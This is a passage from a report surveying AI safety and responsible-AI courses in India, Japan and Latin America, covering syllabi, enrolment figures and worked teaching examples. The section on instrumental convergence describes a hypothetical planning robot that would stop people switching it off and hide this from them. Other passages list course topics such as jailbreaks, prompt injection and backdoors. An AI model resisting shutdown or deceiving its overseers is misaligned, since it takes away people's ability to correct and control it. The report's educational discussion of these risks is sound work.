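**Weeks 5 and 6** have the shortest entry in the outline, "Privacy & Fairness in AI". They probably include machine unlearning, which the course description mentions. This means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 patients' records and one patient withdraws consent. Deleting the record from the database doesn't change the model, and retraining on the other 99,999 records takes a lot of computing. The hospital could instead split the records into 20 groups from the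 start, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions by vote. It would then have to retrain only one model, on about 5,000 records. But each model is trained on fewer patients' records, so the combined system may be less accurate.

As at Zhejiang, the teaching partly follows the teacher's research. Kumaraguru lists unlearning among his current work, along with bias, consistency, fairness and privacy, in *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (2024), his slides for a European research networking event two months before the course began.

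Weeks 7 and 8 cover the most material. They begin with tools for measuring bias and explaining a model's decisions, including SHAP, which divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. For example, a loan program might give an applicant 50 points with no information, 70 with only the income, 60 with only the address and 90 with both. Income adds 20 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 25. By the same method, the address gets 15. Together they account for the 40-point rise from the starting score. A bank might then ask why the address matters so much, since in many Indian towns it can reveal a person's religion or caste.

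The course then covers regulation, including India's data protection act, the EU's data protection and AI laws, ethical approval and informed consent. The outline also lists a "US presidential declaration", probably President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the lecture would have needed an update before the course ran again.

The same two weeks then cover what AGI is and when it might arrive, along with power-seeking and deception under the heading of instrumental convergence. AI Safety Book's *Rogue AIs* explains that more power could help an AI achieve its other goals. A delivery robot can't deliver anything while it is switched off. If it could plan far enough ahead, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off and to hide this from them. The argument applies only to systems that plan, which excludes a simple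 spam filter, but the robot doesn't have to be hostile or want power for its own sake.

Few of the courses in China and Europe teach informed consent so close to power-seeking. The combination could help students who arrive interested in only one of them. But the two weeks that cover AGI also cover several laws and a full set of measurements, so AGI can't get much time.

Weeks 9 and 10 apply the earlier material to law, health care, education and "a few other domains", and end with policy. The outline doesn't list the cases the teachers use, but they could include a legal chatbot that invents a court ruling, or a diagnostic model that works badly for villagers because all its training data came from city hospitals.

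Weeks 11 and 12 replace lectures with panel discussions, "fireside chats" with well-known people and a recorded discussion of research papers. The panels were to include people from industry, universities and "government (possibly)". Because only eight assignments count, a learner who had done well in the first eight weeks could skip the assignments for the last four without losing marks.

The outline does not mention RLHF or alignment by name, although badly specified goals, misgeneralisation and deception are all alignment problems. Kumaraguru's research group, Precog, gives AGI more prominence in another outline, its *Course Materials* page, which lists four modules: capabilities and risks, adversarial robustness, transparency, and AGI. None of the module titles mentions privacy, fairness or the professions. The page also links to student projects from Hyderabad in spring 2026.

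### A bias test in Bengali

The course page doesn't describe the assignments, but a learner could practise the bias measurements from weeks 7 and 8 with any online translator. Bengali is a good language for this because its pronoun *se* (সে) can mean either "he" or "she" and its verbs don't show gender.

The simplest test is to translate *Se daktar* ("he or she is a doctor") and then repeat it with other jobs. If doctors come out as "he" and nurses as "she", the translator is following a stereotype, though neither translation is wrong, because the original doesn't specify gender.

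To count mistakes, the learner has to add a clue:

*Amar bon daktar. Se haspatale kaj kore.* ("My sister is a doctor. She works in a hospital.")

Replacing *bon* (sister) with *bhai* (brother) makes "he" the only correct pronoun. Suppose that the learner writes 100 such pairs about doctors and 100 about nurses, and gets these invented results:

| Job | Wrong pronoun for sisters | Wrong pronoun for brothers | Difference |
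|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 18 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 15 points |
| Nurse | 2 of 100 | 14 of 100 | −12 points |
| Both jobs | 20 of 200 | 17 of 200 | 1.5 points |

The translator is six times as likely to use the wrong pronoun for a female doctor as for a male doctor. This gap nearly disappears in the bottom row, where the learner adds the two jobs together, because their errors go in opposite directions. The translator's combined error rate is 10% for women and 8.5% for men.

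The learner should also check whether the difference for doctors could be chance. Its standard error is:

√(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.03 × 0.97/100) ≈ 0.042

The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the true difference is probably between 7 and 23 points. With only ten pairs, a result such as two errors against none could easily be luck. The calculation also assumes that the sentences are really different, because a learner would get little more from a hundred copies of one sentence with different hospital names than from a single copy.

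The test doesn't identify the cause. The translator may have learned from text in which most doctors were men, or it may translate each sentence separately and so be unable to use the word "sister" when it translates *se*. These faults need different fixes. A developer could also get a perfect score by translating every *se* as "they", but English readers would then miss the person's gender, which Bengali readers can work out from the context.

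The same approach works for chatbots. For example, a learner could ask one in Hindi to assess pairs of job applications that differ only in surname. Indian surnames can reveal caste, and a bias test designed for American users might not cover caste.

### Counting learners

About 43% of the learners who enrolled in 2024 registered for the exam (5,114 of 11,880), which is high for a free online course and for NPTEL. According to the education site Careers360, NPTEL's 733 courses had more than 2.9 million enrolments in total from July to December 2024, and about 920,000 people took exams, or roughly 32%. The average course had about 4,000 enrolments, a third of this one's.

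The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because some people register for an exam but don't take it. Kirti (2025), in *NPTEL Certification Success Rate*, reports that about 86% of those who registered for NPTEL exams up to 2021 took them. At that rate, some 4,400 people would have taken the responsible AI exam, or 37% of those who enrolled, which is still above the average.

Popularity is not the only possible reason. Other courses had very different rates:

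| Course or group | Enrolled | Registered for an exam | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaraguru's first NPTEL course, on online privacy, 2016 | 5,250 | 152 | 3% |
| All NPTEL courses, July–December 2017 | 1,049,265 | 70,316 | 7% |
| Digital ethics, early 2026 | 1,103 | 264 | 24% |
| Responsible & Safe AI Systems, 2024 | 11,880 | 5,114 | 43% |
| One college department, all NPTEL courses, January–April 2024 | 367 | 331 | 90% |

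The department is computer science at K.S.R. College of Engineering in Tiruchengode, a town in southern India. The college's *NPTEL Certification Details* (2024) also shows that 297 of its students passed. Students whose college organises their enrolment and records their results have good reason to sit the exam, so the 43% may mostly reflect how many learners were students who needed credit. This would also help explain why Kumaraguru's share rose from 3% in 2016, since exam-taking rose across NPTEL over the same period.

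Registration for the 2024 exam closed on 16 August, at the end of the fourth week and before the weeks on fairness, law and AGI. The number of registrations therefore doesn't measure whether those topics kept students' interest.

The course ran again from July to October 2025. NPTEL printed the number 5,335 on two learners' certificates from that run, so the number describes the whole course rather than one person. It is probably the number of people who earned a certificate. If so, the course grew, because more people passed in 2025 than registered for the exam in 2024.

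A search found no figures for how many people enrolled or sat the exam in 2025, so a pass rate can't be calculated from the 5,335 successful candidates. Some of them may have enrolled the year before, since NPTEL lets people who missed or failed an exam try again when a course returns, according to its *Reminder*, a notice for a different course. The search also found no confirmation that the course ran in 2026, although SIT's April 2026 syllabus still offers it.

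Even a full set of figures would not measure how much people learned. Kirti's headline divides NPTEL learners into 95% "dropouts" and 5% "achievers", but Kirti also explains that many people enrol only to watch. An engineer who enrolled to understand backdoors and left after watching those lectures would count as a dropout, despite having learned what they wanted to. A pass requires only 40%, so a certificate doesn't guarantee that its holder understood any particular topic.

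### Lecturing to a laptop

Kumaraguru has described teaching on NPTEL, though for the 2016 privacy course. In Precog's *Teaching #PSOSMonNPTEL in a country of a billion*, he writes that after years of answering questions from a room of students, it felt quite different to teach "a class consisting of only one laptop" alone in his office. Preparation also took much longer than he expected.

He still found it very satisfying, mainly because of who could take part. Heads of colleges in smaller cities wrote to say that they had added the course to their curriculum and that their best students were taking it. He considers this reach the biggest advantage of online courses. It matters even more for AI safety, because a small-town college is unlikely to have anyone who researches deception or interpretability.

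To keep some discussion, Kumaraguru held an online question session and a meeting in Delhi, and four of his doctoral students helped with an active mailing list. One learner recalled forum discussions that lasted until 1 a.m. The AI course had more learners and fewer helpers. Precog lists two teaching assistants for 2024, or one for every 5,940 learners, compared with one for about every 1,300 in 2016.

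The course has too few staff to mark individual projects. If all 5,114 people who registered for the exam had submitted a project that took half an hour to mark, the two assistants would each have needed 32 weeks of full-time work. For the campus course, by contrast, a teaching assistant's page, *Responsible and Safe AI systems* (2024), mentions several tutorials and an assignment that the assistant designed and graded.

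This affects some of the course's aims more than others. The teachers want learners to recognise possible harms, know the latest research on making AI safer, and reason about different views of where AI is heading. A quiz can test whether learners recognise data poisoning, but it is much worse at testing whether they can defend a view on when AGI will arrive against someone who disagrees. They could practise that in a seminar of 15 people.

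The teachers seem to have tried to make up for this. BriefRead's *Introduction*, a machine-made summary of the opening lecture that may contain errors, mentions weekly live sessions and an introductory activity. Learners were to watch a 24-minute video and write to the mailing list about what they agreed with, disagreed with and wanted to ask. But if one learner in ten had replied in 2024, the list would have received nearly 1,200 emails, too many for a conversation.

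Kumaraguru advises NPTEL teachers to record their lectures well before they are due. This is sensible for most subjects, but a lecture on when AGI might arrive can go out of date within months. Live sessions and panels are easier to keep current, which is one good reason to use them for the last two weeks.

He also warns that NPTEL learners are "not so well equipped" as students on campus. Someone who has never trained a model may follow a lecture on representation engineering without being able to try it. Kirti recommends small study groups and help from the college's local chapter. A college with 40 students on the course could also have a lecturer run a weekly discussion and mark a short project, such as the Bengali test. The lecturer wouldn't need to be an expert, because the lectures come from Hyderabad and Madras. EffiSciences' self-study groups in France failed partly because they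 offered no credit, set reading or regular mentoring, and an Indian college could provide all three.

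## Campus courses at Indian institutes

Kumaraguru first taught responsible and safe AI in a classroom, at the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad in spring 2024, a few months before the NPTEL course began. The classroom version covers fewer subjects but gives students much more to do. Among other Indian institutes, some spend most of their hours on fairness, explanation and privacy, while others concentrate on language models.

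### Hyderabad's classroom course

A former student describes the course's origins on the blog of Precog, Kumaraguru's research group. The student spent two months in Berkeley on MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, working with Dan Hendrycks, whose textbook Freiburg's seminar follows. Kumaraguru and the student then joined a project with Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, on making language models forget knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Kumaraguru decided to learn more about the area by teaching it, and the student helped choose the material.

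The student calls it the institute's first such course, and "perhaps" India's. IIT Palakkad had already taught responsible AI in 2022, so this course could be India's first only among those that also cover dangers such as deception and loss of control.

The spring 2026 edition carries four credits and is open to students from any undergraduate, master's or doctoral programme. IIIT Hyderabad's *Syllabus for Courses of Spring 2026* (2025) recommends taking a course in machine learning or a related subject first. The five modules cover AI's capabilities and risks, adversarial attacks, transparency, AGI, and governance and careers. Unlike the NPTEL outline, the syllabus mentions RLHF, in a tutorial. Kumaraguru drew on three other courses, including Princeton's seminar and AGI Safety Fundamentals, which the ENS seminar in France also used as a source.

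The online course spends two weeks on privacy and fairness, but the campus course leaves them out because Sujit Gujar teaches them in a separate course in Hyderabad. Kumaraguru concentrates instead on potentially catastrophic harms. This division works on a campus that offers both courses. An NPTEL learner may never take another course in the field, so the broader online version makes sense too.

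A project counts for half the mark in the Hyderabad course: 30% for the work itself, 12% for a report, and 4% each for a blog post and a video. Assignments and activities count for 30% and quizzes for 20%. In one assignment, students program adversarial attacks and defences, and in another they apply methods for examining a model's internals.

Some of the syllabus is out of date. A tutorial on productivity still refers to Bard, the chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in early 2024, so Kumaraguru may have taught newer material than the syllabus lists.

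### Forty-two hours at Palakkad

Sahely Bhadra taught a three-credit course at IIT Palakkad, in the southern state of Kerala, in early 2022 and again in early 2023. IIT Palakkad's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists no later editions, but it shows how the course divides its time:

| Topic | Hours |
|---|---|
| AI fundamentals | 3 |
| Introduction to responsible AI | 3 |
| Fairness and bias | 9 |
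| Interpretability and explanation | 9 |
| Ethics and accountability | 3 |
| Privacy | 9 |
| Three case studies | 6 |

In the hours on fairness, students learn to reduce bias at three stages. If a bank's program rejects too many good applicants from villages, the bank could add more villagers to the training data, penalise unequal error rates during training, or adjust the cut-off score afterwards. Students also compare group fairness, which might require equal approval rates for villages and cities, with individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar applicants. The two can conflict if incomes differ between villages and cities.

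The sessions on explanation distinguish models that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, from methods for explaining a complicated model after training. For the case studies, the class chooses three areas from a list of five that includes medical diagnosis and recommendation systems.

The course outline doesn't include alignment or loss of control. Bhadra first taught the course before ChatGPT came out, when fewer universities taught either subject.

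### A survey that protects its respondents

The nine hours on privacy include differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. Randomised response, a survey method, is a simple way to achieve it.

Suppose a college wants to know how many of its 1,000 students cheated in an exam. Each student secretly tosses a coin. Students who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whether or not they cheated. Anyone who says "yes" can therefore claim that the coin decided their answer.

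If 400 students say "yes", the college can still estimate the number of cheaters. About 500 students got tails on the first toss, and about 250 of them said "yes" because of the second toss. The other 150 came from the 500 or so students who had to tell the truth, so about 30% of students cheated, or 300 in all.

A cheater says "yes" with a probability of 3/4, and a student who didn't cheat does so with a probability of 1/4. Differential privacy limits the ratio between such probabilities:

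P(answer | cheated) ≤ e^ε × P(answer | didn't cheat)

This has to be true for both answers, and also with "cheated" and "didn't cheat" swapped. The largest ratio here is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.10. A smaller ε means more privacy.

The college can change ε by changing how often students have to tell the truth. If 300 of the 1,000 students really cheated, the results would be:

| Chance of having to tell the truth | ε | Chance that a student who said "yes" cheated | Likely range of the estimate |
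|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1.95 | 75% | 272 to 328 |
| 1/2 | 1.10 | 56% | 245 to 355 |
| 1/4 | 0.51 | 42% | 178 to 422 |

More privacy makes the estimate less accurate, but a larger survey helps. With 1,000 students and the original coin tosses, the estimate could easily be wrong by 5.5 percentage points. With 100,000 students, the margin shrinks to about half a point.

Asking the same question repeatedly weakens the protection. If the college asked ten times and students tossed new coins each time, a student who said "yes" eight times would have a 99.7% chance of being a cheater. The values of ε add up, from 1.10 for one question to 11 for ten.

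If students trusted the college with their true answers, it could add random noise to the total instead. With the same ε of 1.10, a standard method called the Laplace mechanism would keep the published total within three students of the truth about 96% of the time. But anyone who stole the original answers would learn who had cheated.

Developers can protect training data in a similar way, by limiting each example's influence on the model and adding noise during training. This defends against membership inference, one of the privacy attacks taught at Zhejiang. Palakkad's course also covers federated learning, in which hospitals, for example, train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital sends only changes to the model, but those changes can reveal something about its patients, so developers sometimes combine the two methods.

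### Assignments on language models

Students can prove how private the cheating survey is with a few lines of arithmetic, but exercises on language models rarely allow such a proof, so students have to run tests.

The page for IIT Kharagpur's spring 2026 course on language-model safety lists 17 topics, including RLHF, jailbreaks, machine unlearning, watermarking and ways to supervise very capable systems (IIT Kharagpur, 2026). Two programming assignments count for 25% of the mark, two exams for 60% and random attendance checks for 15%. The page gives deadlines for the assignments but doesn't describe their content.

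In an exercise on "task vectors", one of the topics, students might train a copy of a model on abusive text and find that one of its weights rises from 0.50 to 0.62. They would then subtract the difference, 0.12, from the original weight, leaving 0.38. Doing this for every weight should make the model less abusive. But the subtraction could also damage the model's grammar or miss some kinds of abuse, so the students would have to test the model on many prompts, both hostile and ordinary. There is no equivalent of ε to limit how abusive the model can be on a prompt that nobody tried.

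The Kharagpur course also covers activation patching, which can show whether a model uses the information that probing finds. Suppose a language model assesses two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion, and a student copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other. If the decision changes, the copied values affect it.

Kharagpur's course description includes norms and policies in its definition of AI safety, but all 17 topics are technical. Animesh Mukherjee, one of the course's two teachers, covers some of the social questions in *AI and Ethics*, another course that spring. It is mostly about fairness, with topics ranging from criminal justice to food delivery. The two classes meet on the same days at different times, so a student could take both.

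### Combining alignment and fairness

Arpit Agarwal teaches "Human-Centered AI: From Learning Models to Responsible Systems" (CS6103) to graduate students and senior undergraduates. Agarwal's *Research Group* page lists the group's students at IIT Bombay. The schedule in Agarwal (2025) has 22 sessions of 90 minutes. The course starts with alignment and RLHF, then covers subjects such as recommendation systems, privacy, red-teaming, fairness and governance. Privacy gets two sessions (three hours), a third of the time it gets at Palakkad. Agarwal's teaching page lists the course again for spring 2026.

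Agarwal follows RLHF with two sessions on crowdsourcing, a sensible order because RLHF often relies on paid workers to compare answers. If each worker independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time, and a majority of five about 84%. But adding workers won't help if most of them prefer flattering answers to correct ones, because their mistakes don't cancel out.

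Vijay Keswani's "Responsible AI" (*COL 8381/864*), probably at IIT Delhi judging by its course code, puts more emphasis on India. The readings for early 2026 include a paper on rethinking fairness for India, an article on why generative models don't understand caste, and a study of how health workers in rural India view explanations from AI. Students later spend two weeks on alignment. For the first week, they must read 30 pages of the survey by Yang's group in Beijing, along with papers from American researchers. A project counts for about half the mark, weekly assignments for about 30% and participation for 20%.

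A project on caste could use both halves of Keswani's course. For example, students could train a chatbot on people's preferences and test whether it then gave worse career advice to applicants with Dalit surnames. A fairness course might teach them how to measure the difference but not how preference training could have caused it.

### Two weeks in Chennai, or online

Students whose own institutes don't teach AI safety can sometimes take a short course elsewhere. The Indian branch of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, held a summer school on responsible and safe AI at IIT Madras, in Chennai, from 2 to 15 June 2024 (CeRAI, *ACM India Summer School on Responsible & Safe AI*, 2024). The school was aimed at students who wanted to do advanced research on subjects such as unlearning, interpretability and bias (ACM India, 2024). Places were selective, and successful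 applicants received reading to do beforehand.

Summer schools of this kind are cheap but small. The following year, ACM India charged 3,000 rupees plus 18% tax, which covered food and lodging but not travel. Each school had 40 places (ACM India, 2025). None of that year's five schools was about AI safety, though one was on AI for social good, the closest topic. A related winter school on explainable and robust AI, held in December 2024, drew participants from 22 institutions, according to SRM University AP's *ACM Winter School 2024* (2024).

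IIT Madras CODE also sells a two-week certificate programme, *Responsible AI-Tour*, mainly for people who make high-level policy or business decisions in the AI industry. CODE recommends that participants have a basic knowledge of machine learning. The programme costs 23,600 rupees (about US$280) including 18% tax, almost 24 times the fee for an NPTEL exam. Ravindran teaches it with Krishna Ravi Srinivas, an adjunct professor at a law university in Hyderabad.

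The first week covers the principles of responsible AI and AI failures, including invented facts, prompt injection and deepfakes. The second covers bias measurements, audits and law, and its outline closely matches part of the NPTEL course. For the October 2024 group, IIT Madras released recorded lectures on Fridays and held live online sessions on Saturdays, according to NPTEL's *Responsible AI* (2024). Participants needed 75% for the highest certificate, with marks based on assignments, quizzes and attendance at the live sessions.

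The outline doesn't mention AGI, deception or loss of control. Two weeks is short, and most companies are more likely to face a privacy complaint than a model that resists shutdown. Still, these executives may have to decide whether to give an AI agent access to a payment system, so one session on how people could lose control of such an agent would be useful.

### Who gets a place

Campus courses mostly reach students who have got into a selective technical institute and studied some machine learning. Electives also attract people who are already interested. Saha's *Ethics in AI*, a course proposal at IIT Kanpur dated May 2026, could reach students without that interest, because the course seems to be compulsory for undergraduates in intelligent systems. It would have 14 lectures of 50 minutes, including three on alignment and three on policy. The proposal's approval section was still blank.

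Students at colleges without AI researchers are the largest group these courses don't reach. Some can take the NPTEL course for credit, and others may get a local version of a course that a researcher designed. An unofficial timetable site for Kerala lists an elective, also called *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, that repeats many of Palakkad's topics almost word for word and uses the same two textbooks. It adds the Laplace mechanism and more on security, but lasts 36 hours instead of Palakkad's 42.

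Palakkad expects students to be able to make models fairer and remove bias from data, whereas students in the Kerala elective are mostly expected to describe or understand such methods. Written exams and tests count for 80 of the elective's 100 marks, and an assignment or small project for only 15. A student could therefore pass by memorising definitions, such as that of differential privacy.

The cheating survey would be a good exercise for such a college, because it needs only coins and a lecturer who can follow the arithmetic. In a class of 60 where 18 students had cheated, the estimate could easily fall between 5 and 31. Students would see how much accuracy a small survey loses by protecting privacy.

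## A graduate course in Japan and what its students reported

A graduate class on AI safety at Shibaura Institute of Technology, a private university in Tokyo, teaches students to recognise how an AI system might fail, plan a test for that failure and argue for a safeguard. Unlike the students in Hyderabad, who program attacks and defences, they do no programming. The teachers have published a survey of what students thought they had learned.

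Phan and colleagues don't name the course in their article, but their description matches the official 2024 syllabus, *Artificial Intelligence*, for "Artificial Intelligence: Applications & Safety" at Shibaura Institute of Technology. Phan Xuan Tan teaches the course in English. It is mainly for master's and doctoral students, but exchange students, including undergraduates, can join. In 2024 it had 35 students, who worked in seven groups.

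Many students in Japan already use generative AI, but they may not have thought about how it fails. The article reproduces a 2021 survey of Japanese students' moral concerns about AI, in which 58% chose unemployment. Mistakes by AI, malicious AI and security breaches got about 3% each.

### Seven Wednesday mornings

Each class began with up to 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks. After a break, the groups spent an hour on an assigned topic and half an hour presenting their conclusions and questioning one another. The syllabus set 190 minutes of homework a week.

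The first two weeks covered machine learning, from basic models to early generative ones. In the first group discussion, students worked on topics such as overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Learning about overfitting helps prepare students for safety testing, because a model can look reliable if people test it only on familiar cases.

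In week 3 a guest explained, without code, how to build a transformer, and the class then began studying alignment. Students learned to distinguish outer alignment (whether developers reward the right thing) from inner alignment (whether the system learns the goal they reward). Outer alignment fails when developers reward a pleasing answer over a correct one. The CoinRun program's tendency to run right is an example of an inner alignment failure.

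Week 4 was the midterm. Each team presented one kind of failure, such as hallucination, with some ways to test for it and one or two remedies. A second guest spoke about corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off.

In weeks 5 and 6, the course returned to inner and outer alignment, then moved on to benchmarks, interpretability tools, governance and AGI. Students discussed constitutional AI and "model steering", which is similar to the representation engineering in the NPTEL course. A third guest covered the safety of agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or running programs. Teams presented their final projects in week 7.

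The 2024 syllabus for the Shibaura course lists Blaine Rogers of Noeon Research, Domenic Denicola of Google and Esben Kran of Apart Research as guests. Rogers, who helped teach the course, also represented AI Safety Tokyo, a monthly discussion group that compares its meetings to seminars for "the intro-to-safety course that your university doesn't offer yet".

According to the article, attendance counted for 20% of the mark, the midterm for 30%, and the final presentation and report for 50%, but the syllabus splits the marks equally between presentation and discussion. Under the syllabus, any late arrival also counts as an absence and students who miss more than a third of the classes get no credit, so arriving late three times would have been enough to fail.

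### A risk assessment, from hazard to safeguard

For the final project, each team chose a different topic and wrote a research plan of more than two pages. The plan had to identify the risk, the people affected and the possible harms. It also had to propose tests, define success and justify a safeguard. The article doesn't reproduce any of the projects, so the example below is fictional but follows the teachers' instructions.

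A coastal city in Japan wants a chatbot that answers residents' questions in several languages. The hazard the team considers is that the chatbot could send someone to the wrong place when a tsunami is coming. Japanese cities designate emergency evacuation sites separately for each type of disaster, so a school near the harbour might be safe in a fire but deadly in a tsunami. Tourists and newly arrived students are most at risk, because they may not be able to check the answer against Japanese signs.

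The team suspects that the chatbot makes more mistakes in languages for which it had less training text. It writes 200 questions in Japanese and asks fluent speakers to translate them into English and Vietnamese. In some questions, the writer misspells place names or insists that the school is safe, as a frightened person might. The team counts an answer as dangerous if it recommends a site that isn't on the city's tsunami list. Before testing, the team decides that the chatbot may give at most one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions in any language.

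Suppose a trial then gives these results:

| Language | Dangerous answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| English | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Vietnamese | 14 of 200 | 7% |

The chatbot fails in English and Vietnamese, and 200 questions are too few to show that it passes in Japanese. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 answers are dangerous, the team would need to ask about 3,000 questions and get no dangerous answers.

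A filter that detects questions about evacuation and shows the city's official tsunami map instead of the chatbot's answer is a better safeguard than a label saying "answers may be wrong". The label would be easy to add, but it wouldn't help someone who has ten minutes to reach high ground. If the filter caught 98% of such questions in Vietnamese, the rate of dangerous answers would fall from 70 per 1,000 to 1.4, which is still over the limit. The real rate could be higher, because a strangely worded question might cause both the filter and the chatbot to fail.

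The team therefore proposes that the city replace the chatbot with the map for everyone while a tsunami warning is in force. For a few hours, residents would be unable to ask the chatbot about water or medicine. The filter would still be useful in the minutes between an earthquake and the warning. The city would also have to keep the map up to date, because an error would now affect everyone.

A team could plan all of this without programming and try some of the questions by hand. The teachers marked projects on the clarity of the risk analysis, the choice of tests, the quality of the evidence and argument, and how well the team communicated.

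One group's project later became a peer-reviewed paper at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Phan and colleagues don't name the paper or say how much work the students did after the course, or who helped them. Because people outside the course reviewed it, the paper is better evidence of that group's ability than a survey answer. But it is one success among seven groups, and Phan and colleagues call it anecdotal.

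### Nineteen answers

The university sent all 35 students an anonymous, voluntary questionnaire at the end of the course, and 19 replied. Three questions asked how far they had achieved a learning goal, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("sufficiently"). Two more asked about their own engagement and their satisfaction. The article gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of students:

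| Question | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics of machine learning | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Range of applications | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning about ethics and safety | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Own engagement | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Satisfaction | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4.2 |

On each learning goal, 16 of the 19 students who replied gave themselves a 4 or 5. The other 16 students in the class didn't reply, so the share for the whole class could be anywhere from 46% to 91%, depending on how they would have answered.

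Two students answered "not at all" to each learning question, and nobody chose 2. They may have been the same two students, and they may have either learned very little or read the scale backwards. Phan and colleagues suggest three reasons for the low scores: some students arrived knowing little machine learning, some had expected to write code, and the compressed timetable made it hard to catch up after a missed class.

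Ten students answered each of the questionnaire's two open questions. Several wrote that they had gained a basic understanding of machine learning or become more aware of alignment, and some planned to study further with code. Others wanted the course to be "more technical with actual coding", or asked for fewer or deeper guest talks, more specific cases and more structured discussion.

The three learning questions closely follow the three goals in Shibaura's syllabus, so they were probably not written to measure the skills the article emphasises. The article reports that students became more confident in planning tests and safeguards, but none of the five scored questions asked specifically about that. A student who felt able to discuss the ethics of AI could have given a 5 for "ethics and safety" without being able to plan the tsunami test.

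### What a test would add

The survey is reasonable evidence that a safety course without programming can satisfy most of the students who reply, but it can't show how much they learned. A student who understood machine learning before the course could truthfully report having achieved the goal of understanding it, and one who enjoyed the class might give high marks to everything. Students marking everything highly could also explain why the scores for safety and machine learning are so similar, which Phan and colleagues take as a sign that teaching the two together worked.

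Testing students before and after the course would measure the change directly. The teachers could describe an unfamiliar AI failure and ask students to identify the risk, plan a test and choose a safeguard. They would need two equally difficult versions, with half the class taking each first, so that nobody could remember the answers. The markers shouldn't know which papers came from the end of the course.

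If the average score rose from 8 to 14 out of 20, some of that rise might come from practice at the test, other courses or news about AI. If the average for a comparison group of Shibaura students who took a different machine-learning course rose from 8 to 11 over the same seven weeks, the best estimate of the safety course's effect would be 3 points, not 6.

With 35 students in each group and individual gains that typically vary by 4 points around the average, the 95% range for that effect would be about 1 to 5 points. If only 19 students in each group took both tests, the range would widen to about 0.4 to 5.6 points, so a small course might have to combine results from several years.

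A comparison group could still differ from the class, because students who choose a safety course may be keener to learn about the subject than those who don't. If too many people applied, the university could choose students by lottery and test those not selected as well, then offer them a place the following year. Another test six months later would show whether the skills lasted.

Phan and colleagues recognise much of this. They say satisfied students may be over-represented and that the survey can't prove the course caused any gains. They plan to test students before and after the course and to mark reports against fixed criteria.

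### The course after 2024

Shibaura Institute of Technology's 2025 syllabus divides the seven weeks into 14 units and lists two guest talks instead of three. Stefania Druga, formerly of Google DeepMind, was to speak on using tests to guide the development of apps. Harold Godsoe, who advises on AI risk at a Tokyo law firm, was to speak on governance, which students then discuss in groups in the next unit. The course now requires some prior knowledge of machine learning, whereas the 2024 syllabus required only linear algebra and calculus.

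These changes fit the students' comments, and the 2026 plan, also from Shibaura Institute of Technology, keeps them. But it doesn't list the introductory videos, readiness quiz or short demonstrations proposed in the article. It also omits agents and corrigibility, although reward misspecification, deception and goal misgeneralisation remain. Phan may cover agents in discussion, and they are worth the class time now that companies use them for real work.

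Since 2025, Shibaura has shared the opening sessions with Phenikaa University in Vietnam. Le Minh Huy of Phenikaa teaches the basics of machine learning, and Vietnamese students join the group discussions online. Phenikaa's students take part through a course called "Advanced Deep Learning", and the shared sessions end before alignment begins, so this is not a Vietnamese course on AI safety. Finding out what universities in South Korea, Taiwan and the rest of Southeast Asia teach would take separate searches in the local languages.

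### Responsible AI at the Institute of Science Tokyo

Japan's government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024, but Phan and colleagues found relatively few Japanese courses that taught both how models work and how to test their safety systematically. "Responsible Artificial Intelligence", a graduate course that Jun Sakuma teaches in English at the Institute of Science Tokyo, covers some of this material.

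The 2025 version had seven classes, each with an exercise. After an introduction, Sakuma spent four classes on discriminative models, which sort inputs into categories. These covered fairness, privacy, attacks and explanation, one per class. The last two classes covered privacy and attacks in language models. Questions at the start of each lecture counted for 65% of the mark and a final report for 35%.

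Sakuma's students need more mathematics than Phan's, including probability and statistics, and they study the theory of why models work on data they haven't seen. The outline doesn't include alignment or loss of control. The course is closer to the responsible AI course at IIT Palakkad, though much shorter. The Institute of Science Tokyo scheduled it twice a week in 2024 and once a week in 2025, and apparently cut it from two credits to one.

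The institute has also taught a broader course on AI ethics and governance. According to the Institute of Science Tokyo, its teachers in 2024 included Kenji Suzuki, who works on AI ethics at Sony, and the second class was on "Data Security and Safety of AI". In the 2023 version, students were to learn the "concept of safety of AI systems" in that class, according to the institute. Safety shared the session with data security, so there was probably time for little more than definitions.

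## Latin America, where outside programmes do much of the teaching

Volunteers and non-profits do much of the AI safety teaching in Latin America, but in February 2024 the University of Buenos Aires (UBA) approved a 64-hour postgraduate course on the safety of artificial general intelligence. That is more than four times the class time of the latest listed version of the ENS seminar in France. The other university courses that can be confirmed in the region are mostly about cybersecurity, ethics or law.

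### The course in Buenos Aires

*Seeking submissions for short AI safety course proposals* advertised for a lecturer to teach 15 hours of introductory AI safety at a computer science school at the University of Buenos Aires (UBA) in July 2023, with travel and hotel paid. The notice doesn't name the school, but the dates match those of UBA's annual Escuela de Ciencias Informáticas. That school's *Programa de cursos y actividades 2023* lists nine courses, none about AI safety.

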